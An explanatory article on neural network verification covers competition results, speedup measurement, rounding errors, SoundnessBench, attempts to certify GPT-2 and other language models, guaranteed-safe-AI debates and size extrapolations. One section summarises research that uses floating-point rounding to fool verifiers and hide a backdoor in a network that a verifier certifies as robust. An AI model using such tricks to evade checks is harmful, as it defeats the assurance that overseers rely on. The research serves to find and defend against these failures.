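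The speedup ratios on ACAS Xu range from 280 to 48,000. They are lowest where Reluplex was already fairly quick, partly because PyRAT takes about a second even on the easiest proofs. The organisers also subtract each tool's start-up time, which is 7.5 seconds for PyRAT, and including it would lower the ratio for property 4 to about 35. However, the competition has awarded no bonus for speed since 2024, so a team gains nothing by cutting a proof from ten seconds to one. NeuralSAT took between 11 and 14 seconds on most of its ACAS Xu proofs, however hard they were for other tools, which suggests that its times reflect a fixed schedule of steps more than the difficulty of the problem.

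### Small gains on the image classifiers

The competition's scores for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet can't show progress between years. The organisers score each tool on a benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's points, so the best tool gets 100 whether it decides half the instances or all of them. Changes in ranking don't show progress either, including those among the six tools that entered in all three years.

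| Tool | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1st, GPU | 1st, GPU | 1st, GPU |
| PyRAT | 2nd, no GPU | 3rd, no GPU | 3rd, GPU |
| nnenum | 4th, no GPU | 6th, no GPU | 11th, no GPU |
| NNV | 5th, no GPU | 5th, GPU | 5th, GPU |
| CORA | 7th, GPU | 4th, GPU | 6th, GPU |
| NeuralSAT | 8th, GPU | 2nd, GPU | 4th, GPU |

A tool's place in the competition depends on which other tools entered and which benchmarks counted. The regular track grew from 12 benchmarks in 2024 to 16 in 2025 and 24 in 2026. NeuralSAT fell from second place in 2025 to fourth in 2026, but the published descriptions list exactly the same version for both years, so if the listing is right, changes in the tool did not cause the fall. One of Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future competitions is to include benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year.

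The 2025 and 2026 editions of the image benchmarks used the same three networks, image-filtering method and limit of 100 seconds per instance. The choice of machines has not changed since 2024, according to the report by Brix and colleagues on that year's competition, and α,β-CROWN used the same type each time. Any gains α,β-CROWN made over those years therefore came from its software, unless the sampled images changed.

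Zhou and colleagues' comparison better measures these gains because it used identical hardware. The methods that the α,β-CROWN team added in 2024 and 2025 together produced only 12 more proofs out of 200 on CIFAR-100 and nine more on TinyImageNet.

Large speedups on ACAS Xu are compatible with only a few extra proofs elsewhere. In the worst case, each further level of splitting doubles the number of cases, so a verifier that is 1,000 times faster can go only about ten levels deeper in the same time. That may be enough to finish a problem that was nearly solved, but an image with hundreds of unstable neurons can need many more levels, in which case even a large speedup leaves the result "unknown".

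### Where the speed came from

Faster hardware explains only part of the progress on ACAS Xu. In 2026 nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University, proved all 139 true properties within the time limit on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. SuperSimple, which also ran without a GPU, decided 92 of the 186 instances, about half the benchmark, using only a gradient attack and modern bounds, with no splitting.

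The same is true of the competition as a whole. SuperSimple decided 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, while α,β-CROWN decided 3,164. On a malware-classification benchmark, SuperSimple decided 149 of 150. A perfect score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a tool handles hard cases well. Konstantin Kaulen, who developed SuperSimple, entered it partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy.

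Tuning is harder to measure. Teams set their tools' parameters before the organisers publish the final test instances, but the ACAS Xu networks and properties have been public since 2017. Some teams tune for each benchmark. NeuralSAT's developers say they don't, and the developer of Agate, a new tool, changed only how many cases it processes at once. Ladner and colleagues would like future competitions to involve less tuning.

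One 2026 benchmark, Relusplitter, checks whether tools depend on particular features of familiar networks. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University take networks from earlier competitions, including ACAS Xu, and rewrite them so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify. The idea is to replace stable neurons with unstable ones. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is always on and simply outputs z. The expression

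2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but it uses two ReLUs that can each be on or off. A verifier that bounds them separately loses the exact answer, even though the network behaves exactly as before.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 120 instances of this benchmark, which include the original networks as well as the rewritten ones. NeuralSAT decided 108, PyRAT 94 and SuperSimple 52. The rewritten versions have three times the original time limit, so these numbers don't measure the slowdown. They do suggest that the two leading tools don't rely on the exact form of the networks they have seen before.

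Training can also make networks easier to verify, as it did for Tjeng and colleagues' digit classifiers. A paper that presents a new verifier together with newly trained networks can therefore report a large gain that comes mostly from the training.

### Why speedups do not multiply

Multiplying the speedups that successive papers report can overstate the total gain. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, and Wang and colleagues claimed up to three more over verifiers based on linear programming. Together, these speedups would make a factor of 100,000 to a million and reduce Reluplex's ten days on ACAS Xu to between one and nine seconds. PyRAT took about 290 seconds, excluding start-up time.

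The speedup factors can't be multiplied together because they were measured on different problems. Tjeng and colleagues measured theirs on tiny digit classifiers, and Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 networks. Suppose problems A and B each take 1,000 seconds. One paper cuts A to 10 seconds and leaves B unchanged, and the next cuts B to 10 seconds and leaves A unchanged. Each paper can correctly report a 100-fold speedup, but together they make each problem only 100 times faster, not 10,000.

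Multiplying separate speedups can also underestimate their combined effect. Xu and colleagues tested two changes on the easy properties of the Base network. Processing many cases at once multiplied the speed by 0.9, and adjusting the slopes multiplied it by 5.6. The product is about 5, but the two changes together multiplied the speed by 44.

Timeouts also distort averages. With a limit of 100 seconds, an instance that would take an old verifier 10,000 seconds counts as 100 seconds in the average. If a new verifier needs 1,000 seconds, its result also counts as 100, so the average doesn't show the tenfold speedup. If the new verifier needs 50 seconds, the recorded speedup is a factor of 2, but the real one is 200.

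Leaving timeouts out of the average can make a better verifier look slower. A verifier that solves ten easy instances in one second each has an average of one second. If an improved version solves the same ten just as fast and ten harder ones in 50 seconds each, its average rises to 25.5 seconds. Ladner and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting how many instances each tool decides within a given time.

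Even a fair average over the same instances may not be enough to choose a tool, because the faster tool can vary by instance. On one ACAS Xu instance of property 1, nnenum took 77.5 seconds and PyRAT took 1.9, but on one instance of property 3, nnenum took 0.05 seconds and PyRAT took 0.87. Tools also differ in which instances they can decide. In the benchmark of classifiers with certified training, α,β-CROWN decided five more of the 60 instances than Vibecheck, but Vibecheck found a counterexample to one property that no other tool decided.

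Matthias König, Annelot Bosman and colleagues studied such differences in 2024, in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*. They ran several verifiers on 79 networks as an ordinary user would, without the benchmark-specific adjustments that competition teams make. No verifier was best on all instances, and the tools complemented each other enough that running several could be more efficient than running one. The share of instances solved by the best single tool therefore understates what the field can verify. The tool that is best on average may also be a poor choice for a particular network.

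### How rounding can change an answer

A proof about a neural network usually assumes exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds every result. Single precision, a common number format for neural networks, stores 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217, which it rounds to 16,777,216. Now take a network with one neuron,

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216,

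where x lies between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic, y equals x, so the property that y stays below 0.5 is false. In single precision, rounding removes x from the sum, so y is 0 for every permitted input and no test will ever show a violation. A verifier that first cancels the two large constants would correctly report x = 1 as a counterexample, but running the network on that input would give 0. Neither program has a bug in the usual sense. They simply add the same numbers in a different order.

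Trained networks rarely have constants this large. The rounding error in one operation is normally below one part in ten million, so it matters mainly when the output comes very close to its limit, which someone trying to deceive a verifier can arrange.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard efficiently found images for which a complete verifier had wrongly proved an ordinary trained network robust. They also built networks that caused an incomplete verifier to give wrong results. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues attacked the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They used rounding errors to hide a backdoor in a network, so the verifier reported robustness even though a certain pattern in the input changed the network's answer.

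A tool can guard against rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but this makes it slower. PyRAT's developers claimed this protection without qualification in 2025, when the tool ran in the competition without a GPU. In 2026 they moved to a machine with a GPU and claimed it only for calculations on the CPU. Some of PyRAT's extra speed may therefore come from calculations without that guarantee, although its developers do not say which of its 2026 proofs used the GPU.

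Errors can also come from software that a verifier relies on. Brix and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which the verifier Marabou passed the vision-transformer problems to the solver Gurobi. Gurobi sometimes reported that no counterexample was possible when one should have existed. The α,β-CROWN team discovered the problem. Marabou finished third that year.

Reluplex may have given a wrong answer in 2017. Katz and colleagues reported 35 counterexamples and one proof for property 2 on 36 networks. If the 2026 list follows the original order, the same 36 instances now have 34 counterexamples and two proofs, and at least five tools agree on each proof. Rounding or a small change in how the later benchmark states the property could explain the difference.

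### Tests with known answers

If a tool reports that a property holds and nobody can find a counterexample, it's hard to know whether the proof is correct or the tool has a bug. The α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench to tell these cases apart. The designers planted counterexamples in its networks and tried to hide them from gradient attacks, so a tool that reports a proof on one of these instances is wrong.

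In 2025 every property in SoundnessBench was false. Because the description stated this, a team could have avoided all penalties by never reporting a proof. The 2026 version also contains true properties. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT and CORA each proved 14 of the 60 properties. The planted counterexamples were hard to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39, but NeuralSAT found 13, PyRAT 7 and SuperSimple none.

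α,β-CROWN answered all 60 instances and got one wrong. With 59 correct answers it would have won the benchmark, but the penalty of 150 points left it with 440, behind Vibecheck's 530 for 53 correct answers and no errors. A team thus has a strong reason to return "unknown" if it doubts an answer, since one mistake cancels 15 correct results.

Another benchmark builds on the NP-completeness proof in *Reluplex*, which links verification to logic. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generates 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of which he knows to be satisfiable, and turns each into a network. A second output becomes positive for any input that isn't exactly 0 or 1, which rules out solutions with values in between. Four tools answered all 100 instances correctly. SuperSimple received 14 penalties, its only errors that year, perhaps because its gradient search ended close to 0 or 1 instead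 of exactly on them.

### A stricter rule for counterexamples

Before 2026, the organisers allowed a small tolerance for counterexamples to make up for rounding, but this also changed the property being tested. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the output is above 0 for every input within 0.49999 of zero. If the rules allow the input to exceed its range by 0.0001, a tool can submit x = −0.50005, where the output is 0. The organisers would then have both a correct proof and an accepted counterexample for the same property.

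In 2026 the organisers dropped the tolerance for inputs and kept one of 0.0001 for outputs. A counterexample that was valid only within that tolerance earned its tool points but did not count against another tool's proof. The organisers computed the outputs with one specified version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks.

In the example, the input x = −0.49999 is allowed and its output of 0.00001 misses the limit by less than 0.0001, so one tool could still earn points for proving the property and another for reporting a violation. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. They point out that the reference program also rounds, so answers very close to the limit can still depend on how it does the calculation.

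### The errors of 2026

The competition's error count for the regular track combines wrong answers with claims of a violation that lacked a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Errors | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on sentence classifiers, the rest spread widely |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
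| SuperSimple | 14 | Logic formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | Logic formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The five other tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no errors. Agate's developer, David Shriver, traced much of its large error total to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. On the sentence classifiers, 662 properties are false and Agate received 661 penalties, so it may well have detected almost every violation but submitted the wrong input.

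ACT's three errors on ACAS Xu concern properties that several other tools proved, so ACT probably reported violations that do not exist. Without its penalties, NeuralSAT would have scored about 1,866 points instead of 1,726 and finished ahead of PyRAT, which had 1,814.

These counts can overstate the number of wrong proofs because they include missing counterexamples. They can also miss wrong proofs, since a wrong proof is counted only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Only SoundnessBench and the logic formulas were designed to test correctness, and they make up 160 of the 3,373 instances. On the others, α,β-CROWN's one error in more than 3,000 answers means that competing tools almost never showed it to be wrong, which is good evidence that its answers are correct but doesn't guarantee it.

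### Answers that are not proofs

Some tools also return "proven" on evidence weaker than a proof. NNV and its successor n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, normally compute a set that contains every possible output. For larger networks they can also use conformal prediction, which runs the network on sampled inputs and derives limits on the output that hold with a stated probability. SobolBox also relies on sampling, and its developer says its "proven" answers are unsound.

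Random sampling is an unreliable way to find rare violations. At radius 0.51, the two-neuron network violates its property on about 1% of the inputs, so a hundred random samples would miss the violation 37% of the time. In an image problem, adversarial examples can take up a far smaller share of the region, and even millions of samples may include none.

The competition awards such an answer the same ten points as a proof unless someone refutes it. It credits NNV with 1,028 proven properties, n2v with 632 and SobolBox with 204, without separating them by method. SobolBox's 115 positive answers on ACAS Xu were all correct, so an unsound method can do well on easy problems. But adding these totals together would mix proofs with well-supported guesses. The largest results for image classifiers and VGG-16 come from α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which do not use sampling to prove properties.

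Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require a written proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds. A separate program could then check each step, so users would only have to trust the checker instead of a large verifier and the commercial solver it may call. Some verifiers already produce such proofs, but the 2026 rules did not require them.

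## The distance to language models with billions of parameters

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG-16. Although its parameter count alone should put it within reach of complete verifiers, the published guarantees for it cover only single layers, a modified version of the network or extremely small changes to the input, and some of them rest on sampling. The largest open-weight models now have thousands of times as many parameters. Language models are also harder to verify than image classifiers of the same size.

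### Parameters and hidden units

Mistral Large 4, a 2026 model whose weights anyone can download, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, 7,600 times as many as VGG-16. It uses about 49 billion of them for any one token (a word or part of a word), which reduces the ratio to about 350. The other parameters belong to "experts", parts of the network that the model switches on only for certain tokens. The smaller ratio doesn't always apply to verification, because different inputs in the region being verified may activate different experts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their main closed models, so their ratios are unknown.

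Counting hidden units gives a closer comparison with the ReLU counts of image classifiers. Each layer of a language model has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and the feed-forward block applies the same hidden neurons to each token separately. The number of hidden units per token is the number of layers times the feed-forward width. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) lists both figures for five open-weight models. Google's Gemma 2 2B, for example, has 26 layers with a width of 9,216, which makes 239,616 units per token and about 240 million for a text of 1,000 tokens.

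The next table covers four of their models and Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers with a width of 53,248. The last two columns show the number of units for 1,000 tokens divided by the number of ReLUs in VGG-16 (13.6 million) and by the number in the large CIFAR-100 classifier (286,820).

| Model | Parameters | Units per token | Units for 1,000 tokens | Ratio to VGG-16 | Ratio to CIFAR-100 classifier |
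|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 36,864 | 37 million | 2.7 | 130 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | 131,072 | 131 million | 10 | 460 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 1.8 billion | 250,880 | 251 million | 19 | 870 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 239,616 | 240 million | 18 | 840 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 6,709,248 | 6.7 billion | 490 | 23,000 |

The CIFAR-100 ratio is fairer because those properties let every pixel change by a fixed amount, while some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel change. Even tools that only compute bounds rarely go beyond VGG-16. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares eight such methods, and its "very large" group of networks consists of VGG-16 and ResNet50, which has 2.94 million neurons.

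As with images, the number of units that matter depends on what the property allows to vary. These models process each token using only that token and the ones before it, so if only the last token varies, everything computed for the earlier tokens stays fixed. For Gemma 2 2B, that leaves 239,616 units, fewer than in the CIFAR-100 classifier. If the first token varies, the change can reach every later token, and all 240 million units may matter.

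### Products, curves and memory

A count of hidden units leaves out attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. If x lies between −1 and 1, the product x · x is never negative, but a verifier that bounds each factor separately gets a range from −1 to 1. GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head computes an attention weight between each token and itself, and between each token and every earlier one. For 1,000 tokens, that makes about 72 million attention weights, twice the number of feed-forward units. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of attention weights.

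The feed-forward units are also harder to bound than ReLUs. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function that splitting never makes exactly linear. In the Gemma and Llama models, each unit also multiplies two input-dependent values.

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) certifies the effects of removing a skill from a network, and its choice of verifier depends on the architecture. On a toy ReLU network, an exact solver found the largest radius at which the claim holds, and bound propagation found the same radius. The exact solver's linear arithmetic cannot express softmax or layer normalisation, so the paper uses bound propagation alone on a standard transformer. It also runs an attack to see how far the certified radius might be from the true one, which lies between the certified radius and the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds.

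Memory is another obstacle. To prove that GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same, a verifier has to compare it with the 50,256 other tokens in the vocabulary. For a text of 1,000 tokens, one feed-forward layer has about 3.1 million units, so storing a coefficient for every unit and every comparison takes about 620 gigabytes. The same calculation for VGG-16's 999 wrong classes gave 13 gigabytes. A program can handle the comparisons in batches, which takes longer, or spread them over several processors. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies two methods of the second kind, which AI developers use to train models too large for one processor. Adding processors provides more memory but doesn't tighten loose bounds.

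### Text as input and output

Changing every pixel of an image slightly still gives an image, but text can only change by whole tokens. A verifier can put a box around the tokens' embeddings, much as the sentence-classifier benchmark does for whole sentences, but most points in the box don't correspond to any text. Inserting or deleting a word also shifts all the later words to new positions, which a box around the original embeddings doesn't cover.

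The alternative is to work with the texts themselves. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a verifier limited to running the model and checking its outputs may have to try every sequence in the worst case. They propose translating a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a finite number of states for which verification algorithms already exist. But their procedure first fills a table with a row and a column for every sequence up to a chosen length. Even with a maximum length of two tokens, the table for GPT-2's vocabulary would have about 2.5 billion rows. The automaton also only approximates the transformer, so applying a proof about the automaton to the transformer would require a bound on the difference between them.

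Generating a response multiplies the cases to check, because each token becomes part of the input for the next one. If an input region allows two different first tokens, the verifier has to follow two continuations. If every step allows two tokens, there are about a million continuations after 20 tokens. Engineers avoid similar growth for controllers by proving a condition on a single step, such as the Lyapunov condition for the drone. It is hard to say what the equivalent condition would be for a conversation.

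The hardest part of verifying a language model may be defining the property to prove. Local robustness has an exact formula, but "the response is harmless" doesn't. Whether instructions for growing bacteria are harmful depends on who reads them and what that person already knows, and the network's input includes neither. One workaround is to train a second network to label responses as harmful or harmless, and to verify the two together. The proof would then show only that the second network never labels a response from the first as harmful, so the first could still produce harmful responses that the second fails to recognise.

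Precisely stated properties can also be false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word in a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2's prediction of the next token changed in 21% of cases. For each of these sentences, a perfect verifier would return a valid counterexample instead of a guarantee.

### Bounds on GPT-2

Most earlier work on verifying language systems used incomplete methods. *NLP Verification* (2024) sorts it into interval bounds, zonotopes (sets described by a centre and a list of directions) and randomised smoothing, whose guarantees hold with high probability. Recent results on GPT-2 also use zonotopes or extensions of them.

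Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, aim to prove that the token an attention head attends to most stays the same for every input within a small radius. Part of their method uses the fact that a head's attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the first of three weights lies between 0.45 and 0.7, the second between 0.25 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the second weight to exceed the first. But if the first is at least 0.45 and the third at least 0.2, the second can be at most 0.35, so the first is always the largest. Their sets also keep products such as x² as polynomials, which avoids the error in the earlier example.

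The table gives their results. The fourth column is the share of cases in which neither random sampling nor an attack changed the answer, so no correct method could certify a larger share.

| Model and claim | Radius | Certified | No change found | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first layer: most-attended token | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 |
| GPT-2, second layer: most-attended token | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 |
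| GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 2,700 |
| GPT-2, whole network: next token | 0.0005 | 98% | 100% | 22 |
| GPT-2, whole network: next token | 0.001 | 92% | 96% | 22 |
| GPT-2, whole network: next token | 0.002 | 40% | 90% | 22 |

The results for the whole network are not proofs in the sense used for image classifiers. For anything beyond the first layer, Zhang and colleagues replace the preceding layers with a linear approximation and add an error term. They estimate that term from at most a few dozen random inputs and multiply it by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified two next-token predictions that an attack then changed. They raised the factor to 2 for GPT-2 and found no more wrong certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. The larger factor, chosen after seeing failures, makes errors less likely but can't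 rule them out.

They also derive an error bound that doesn't depend on sampling. On a four-layer test transformer, this bound was 1,100 to 2,000 times larger than the sampled estimate by the last layer, so it would probably be too loose to certify much. The first-layer results don't need the error term. The method is still incomplete there but comes close to the upper limit.

The radius is also very small. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest single-token change, so the certified region contains no text other than the original. The results give some information about how stable the network's internal calculations are, but none about what happens when a user rephrases a question.

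Verification can still be useful for research on how models work. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023) found that two first-layer heads in GPT-2 detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 prompts at a radius of 0.0005. They could certify that one head's most-attended token stayed the same on all 60 prompts, but they could certify this for the other head on only one. That second head picked out the repeated name on only 36 of the prompts even when the input was unchanged.

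### Verifying one layer at a time

Ladner and Althoff use real changes of wording, but they verify each layer of GPT-2 separately. They study the replacement networks that researchers use to interpret language models. A feed-forward block is hard to interpret because each neuron responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a wider network to imitate it. Only a few of the wider network's units are active at a time, and each has a label that people can understand. The quality of an interpretation based on this network is limited by how closely the network imitates the original block.

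The property to prove is that, for every input x in a box, no output value of the copy differs from the original by more than δ:

|F(x)ᵢ − C(x)ᵢ| ≤ δ for all i,

where F is the feed-forward block and C is the copy. Ladner and Althoff search for the smallest δ that CORA, an incomplete verifier, can prove. The copy has 24,576 hidden units, eight times as many as the original block, but only one nonlinear layer. For a box of inputs, interval arithmetic gives the exact limits of every unit in that layer. The program can then enclose the copy by a single 768 × 768 matrix plus an error range, without ever building the much larger set of hidden values. The median check took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

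The differences were large, especially in later layers. Attacks also found large differences there, so loose bounds alone don't explain them. Ladner and Althoff also tested sparse autoencoders, replacement networks that reproduce the values passed between layers instead of imitating a feed-forward block. Retraining GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with the verifier's bounds reduced its provable δ by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active labels for a sentence provably stayed in the top 20 under all permitted changes.

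The input boxes come from running GPT-2 on paraphrases of a sentence and recording the values that reach each layer. An untested paraphrase could produce values outside the box, so these results are not yet a guarantee about the whole model. To get that guarantee, Ladner and Althoff propose proving that each layer's possible outputs fit inside the box assumed for the next layer. The work would then grow only in proportion to the number of layers. At the layer they examined most closely, the boxes were still about five times too small. Larger boxes give looser bounds, which require still larger boxes in later layers.

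### Small transformers and single prompts

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on the models' average accuracy. With 64 possible numbers in four positions, there are 16.8 million lists. A program can run a model on every one to get its exact accuracy, but this stops working for longer lists or larger vocabularies.

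A shorter proof uses knowledge of how the network works. These transformers attend more to larger numbers and then copy the number they attend to. If a proof bounds how much attention smaller numbers can receive and how much error the copying can add, it doesn't need to check every list. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs depended on a better understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The method is sound but incomplete, since the proven accuracy can be well below the actual accuracy.

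Small errors without any pattern have been identified as a major obstacle to verifying larger models. If 100 such errors are at most 0.01 each and have random signs, they usually add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. A language model has far more than 100 such errors.

*BEAVER* (2025) bounds the probability that a model obeys a rule on one particular prompt, rather than covering many inputs. The tool explores possible responses token by token and tracks their probabilities. Suppose that after a few steps, finished responses that obey the rule have a total probability of 0.7, those that break it have 0.2, and unfinished ones have 0.1. The probability of obeying the rule must then be between 0.7 and 0.8. If the tool extends the unfinished responses, and 0.06 obey the rule, 0.03 break it and 0.01 are still unfinished, the range narrows to between 0.76 and 0.77.

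The limits are valid whenever the user stops the search. With a cap on response length, the search could in principle reach the exact probability, although the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. BEAVER can handle full language models because it runs the model instead of bounding its layers, so each step takes more computation in a larger network but the limits don't become looser. But the result covers only a single prompt, and changing one word means starting again.

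### Turning a network into code

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people shouldn't expect to prove much about a large network directly. They suggested letting the network learn a task, extracting what it learned as ordinary code, and proving that the code meets its specification. An AI could do the extraction and write the proof, and people would only have to trust the program that checks the proof.

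Researchers have managed parts of this for small tasks. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examines transformers designed so that a program can translate their weights into Python. The SMT solver Z3 searches for an input of a given length on which the extracted program breaks a rule, for example a list it fails to sort. If Z3 finds one, the researchers run the Python code on it to confirm the error. Each length needs a separate check, so a proof for lists of eight numbers does not cover lists of nine.

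*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a network at the scale of GPT-2, but the researchers constructed that network by modifying the model. The proof covers one behaviour, closing a quotation with the right mark, for a declared set of prompts and a few candidate tokens. The researchers found a counterexample outside that set of prompts. The modified network also retains the original's ways of closing quotations alongside the verified part. This result is still very far from a program that replaces a whole language model, and much of what these models have learned may have no short description in code.

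### Guarantees about a surrounding system

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches. Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex, is a co-author. The framework has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier does not have to examine the neural network itself.

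A small example shows how the size of the network can become irrelevant. Suppose a tank loses between 5 and 10 litres of water an hour, and its level must stay between 20 and 90 litres. A language model outputs a rule that, each hour, adds 20 litres if the level is below 50 and nothing otherwise.

1. If the level is between 20 and 50, it rises by 10 to 15 litres and ends up between 30 and 65.
2. If the level is between 50 and 90, it falls by 5 to 10 litres and ends up between 40 and 85.
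3. The level therefore stays within its limits at every hourly check, for as long as the assumption about losses is true.

The proof is the same whether the rule came from an engineer or from a model with a trillion parameters. If the model proposes a rule that fails the check, the system doesn't use it. But the proof depends on the tank losing no more than 10 litres an hour, so it would not apply if the tank leaked 40.

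Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that it applies to the physical world only as far as the model of the world behind it is accurate. The dangers that worry people most, such as an AI that helps someone build a biological weapon, involve living cells and human decisions, and nobody can model these well enough to prove that harm won't occur. He adds that even a good model needs accurate measurements of the starting conditions, and that someone would have to keep inspecting the real system to check that the assumptions still hold.

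Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to several critics in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that the guarantees hold only relative to a world model and that good models are hard to build. She argues that the approach can be worthwhile without covering every use of AI, especially for systems with a limited task. A world model can also include uncertainty, such as the range of losses in the tank example, and a monitor can switch to a safe fallback when measurements leave the assumed range. Writing the assumptions down lets other people examine and dispute them, which is much harder to do with a judgement that a model did well in tests.

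The two sides disagree less about the tank than about general-purpose assistants. Engineers already use proofs of this kind for some controllers, and a controller designed by a language model could be checked the same way. An assistant that talks to millions of people affects the world through what they do with its answers. A useful guarantee would need either a model of those people or limits on the assistant's outputs so strict that it could no longer do most of what people use it for. Faster verification of neural networks would not remove that difficulty.

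## Extrapolating the growth of the frontier

Between 2017 and 2022, the largest network for which a complete verifier had proven anything grew about 10,000-fold in parameters, from ACAS Xu to VGG-16, but VGG-16 is still the largest network in the 2026 competition. At the 2017–2022 rate, verifiers would reach a trillion parameters around 2027, while trends based on ReLU counts give dates that differ by decades. The extra network size that a faster verifier can handle is a better guide to future growth, and for hard image problems it is usually very small.

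### Published forecasts

Dated forecasts of verifiable network size seem to be rare. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes two kinds of work that could make verification practical for modern networks: designing algorithms for neural networks, for example by extending SMT solvers, and designing networks that are easier to verify, for example through their choice of activation function. It concludes that verification could then succeed on many real-world systems, but gives no date or network size. Both kinds of work helped, though not quite as described. The fastest algorithms came from bound propagation on GPUs instead of SMT solvers, and networks became easier to verify mainly because of how researchers trained them.

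Li and colleagues' estimate of 10⁵ neurons for networks with certified training reflects the tools available at the time. In their survey, the most demanding dataset reached was MNIST or CIFAR-10 for complete verifiers and TinyImageNet for linear relaxation, and only methods whose guarantees hold with high probability had reached ImageNet. Complete verifiers have since decided many TinyImageNet instances and a few ImageNet ones. Ladner and colleagues end their report on the 2026 competition with ideas for future editions, but don't predict how large the networks will become.

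In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that can be turned into verified code grows with the network's intelligence. If he is right, the size of network that a verifier can handle directly will matter less. A trend in network size can't confirm or refute the conjecture, because it concerns the programs extracted from networks.

### Fitting a line to the record

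The fits in this section are simple arithmetic on published network sizes, not published forecasts. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters and VGG-16 has 138 million, which is 13.3 doublings in five years, or one every 4.5 months. At that rate, reaching a trillion parameters would take another 12.8 doublings, or a little under five years from 2022.

Results since 2022 don't fit this line. Extrapolated to 2026, it predicts a verified network of about 225 billion parameters, 1,600 times the size of VGG-16. Moving the end point to 2026 changes the doubling time to 8.1 months and the projected date for a trillion parameters to 2035. A line can be fitted exactly through any two points, so neither version is evidence that growth was exponential between them.

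The two networks also pose different problems, because an ACAS Xu property varies five inputs and some VGG-16 properties vary a single pixel. A fairer series includes only image classifiers verified with every pixel allowed to change, and measures their size in ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues verified MNIST classifiers with 4,804 ReLUs in 2018 and the residual network with 107,496 by early 2019. The large CIFAR-100 network of 2022 has 286,820 ReLUs. The last column of the next table extends each trend to 6.7 billion hidden units, the number Llama 3.1 405B uses to process a text of 1,000 tokens.

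| Start | End | Doubling time | 6.7 billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,804 ReLUs, 2018 | 107,496, early 2019 | about 2 months | around 2022 |
| 107,496 ReLUs, early 2019 | 286,820, 2022 | 29 months | late 2050s |
| 107,496 ReLUs, early 2019 | 286,820, 2026 | 5.2 years | about 2100 |
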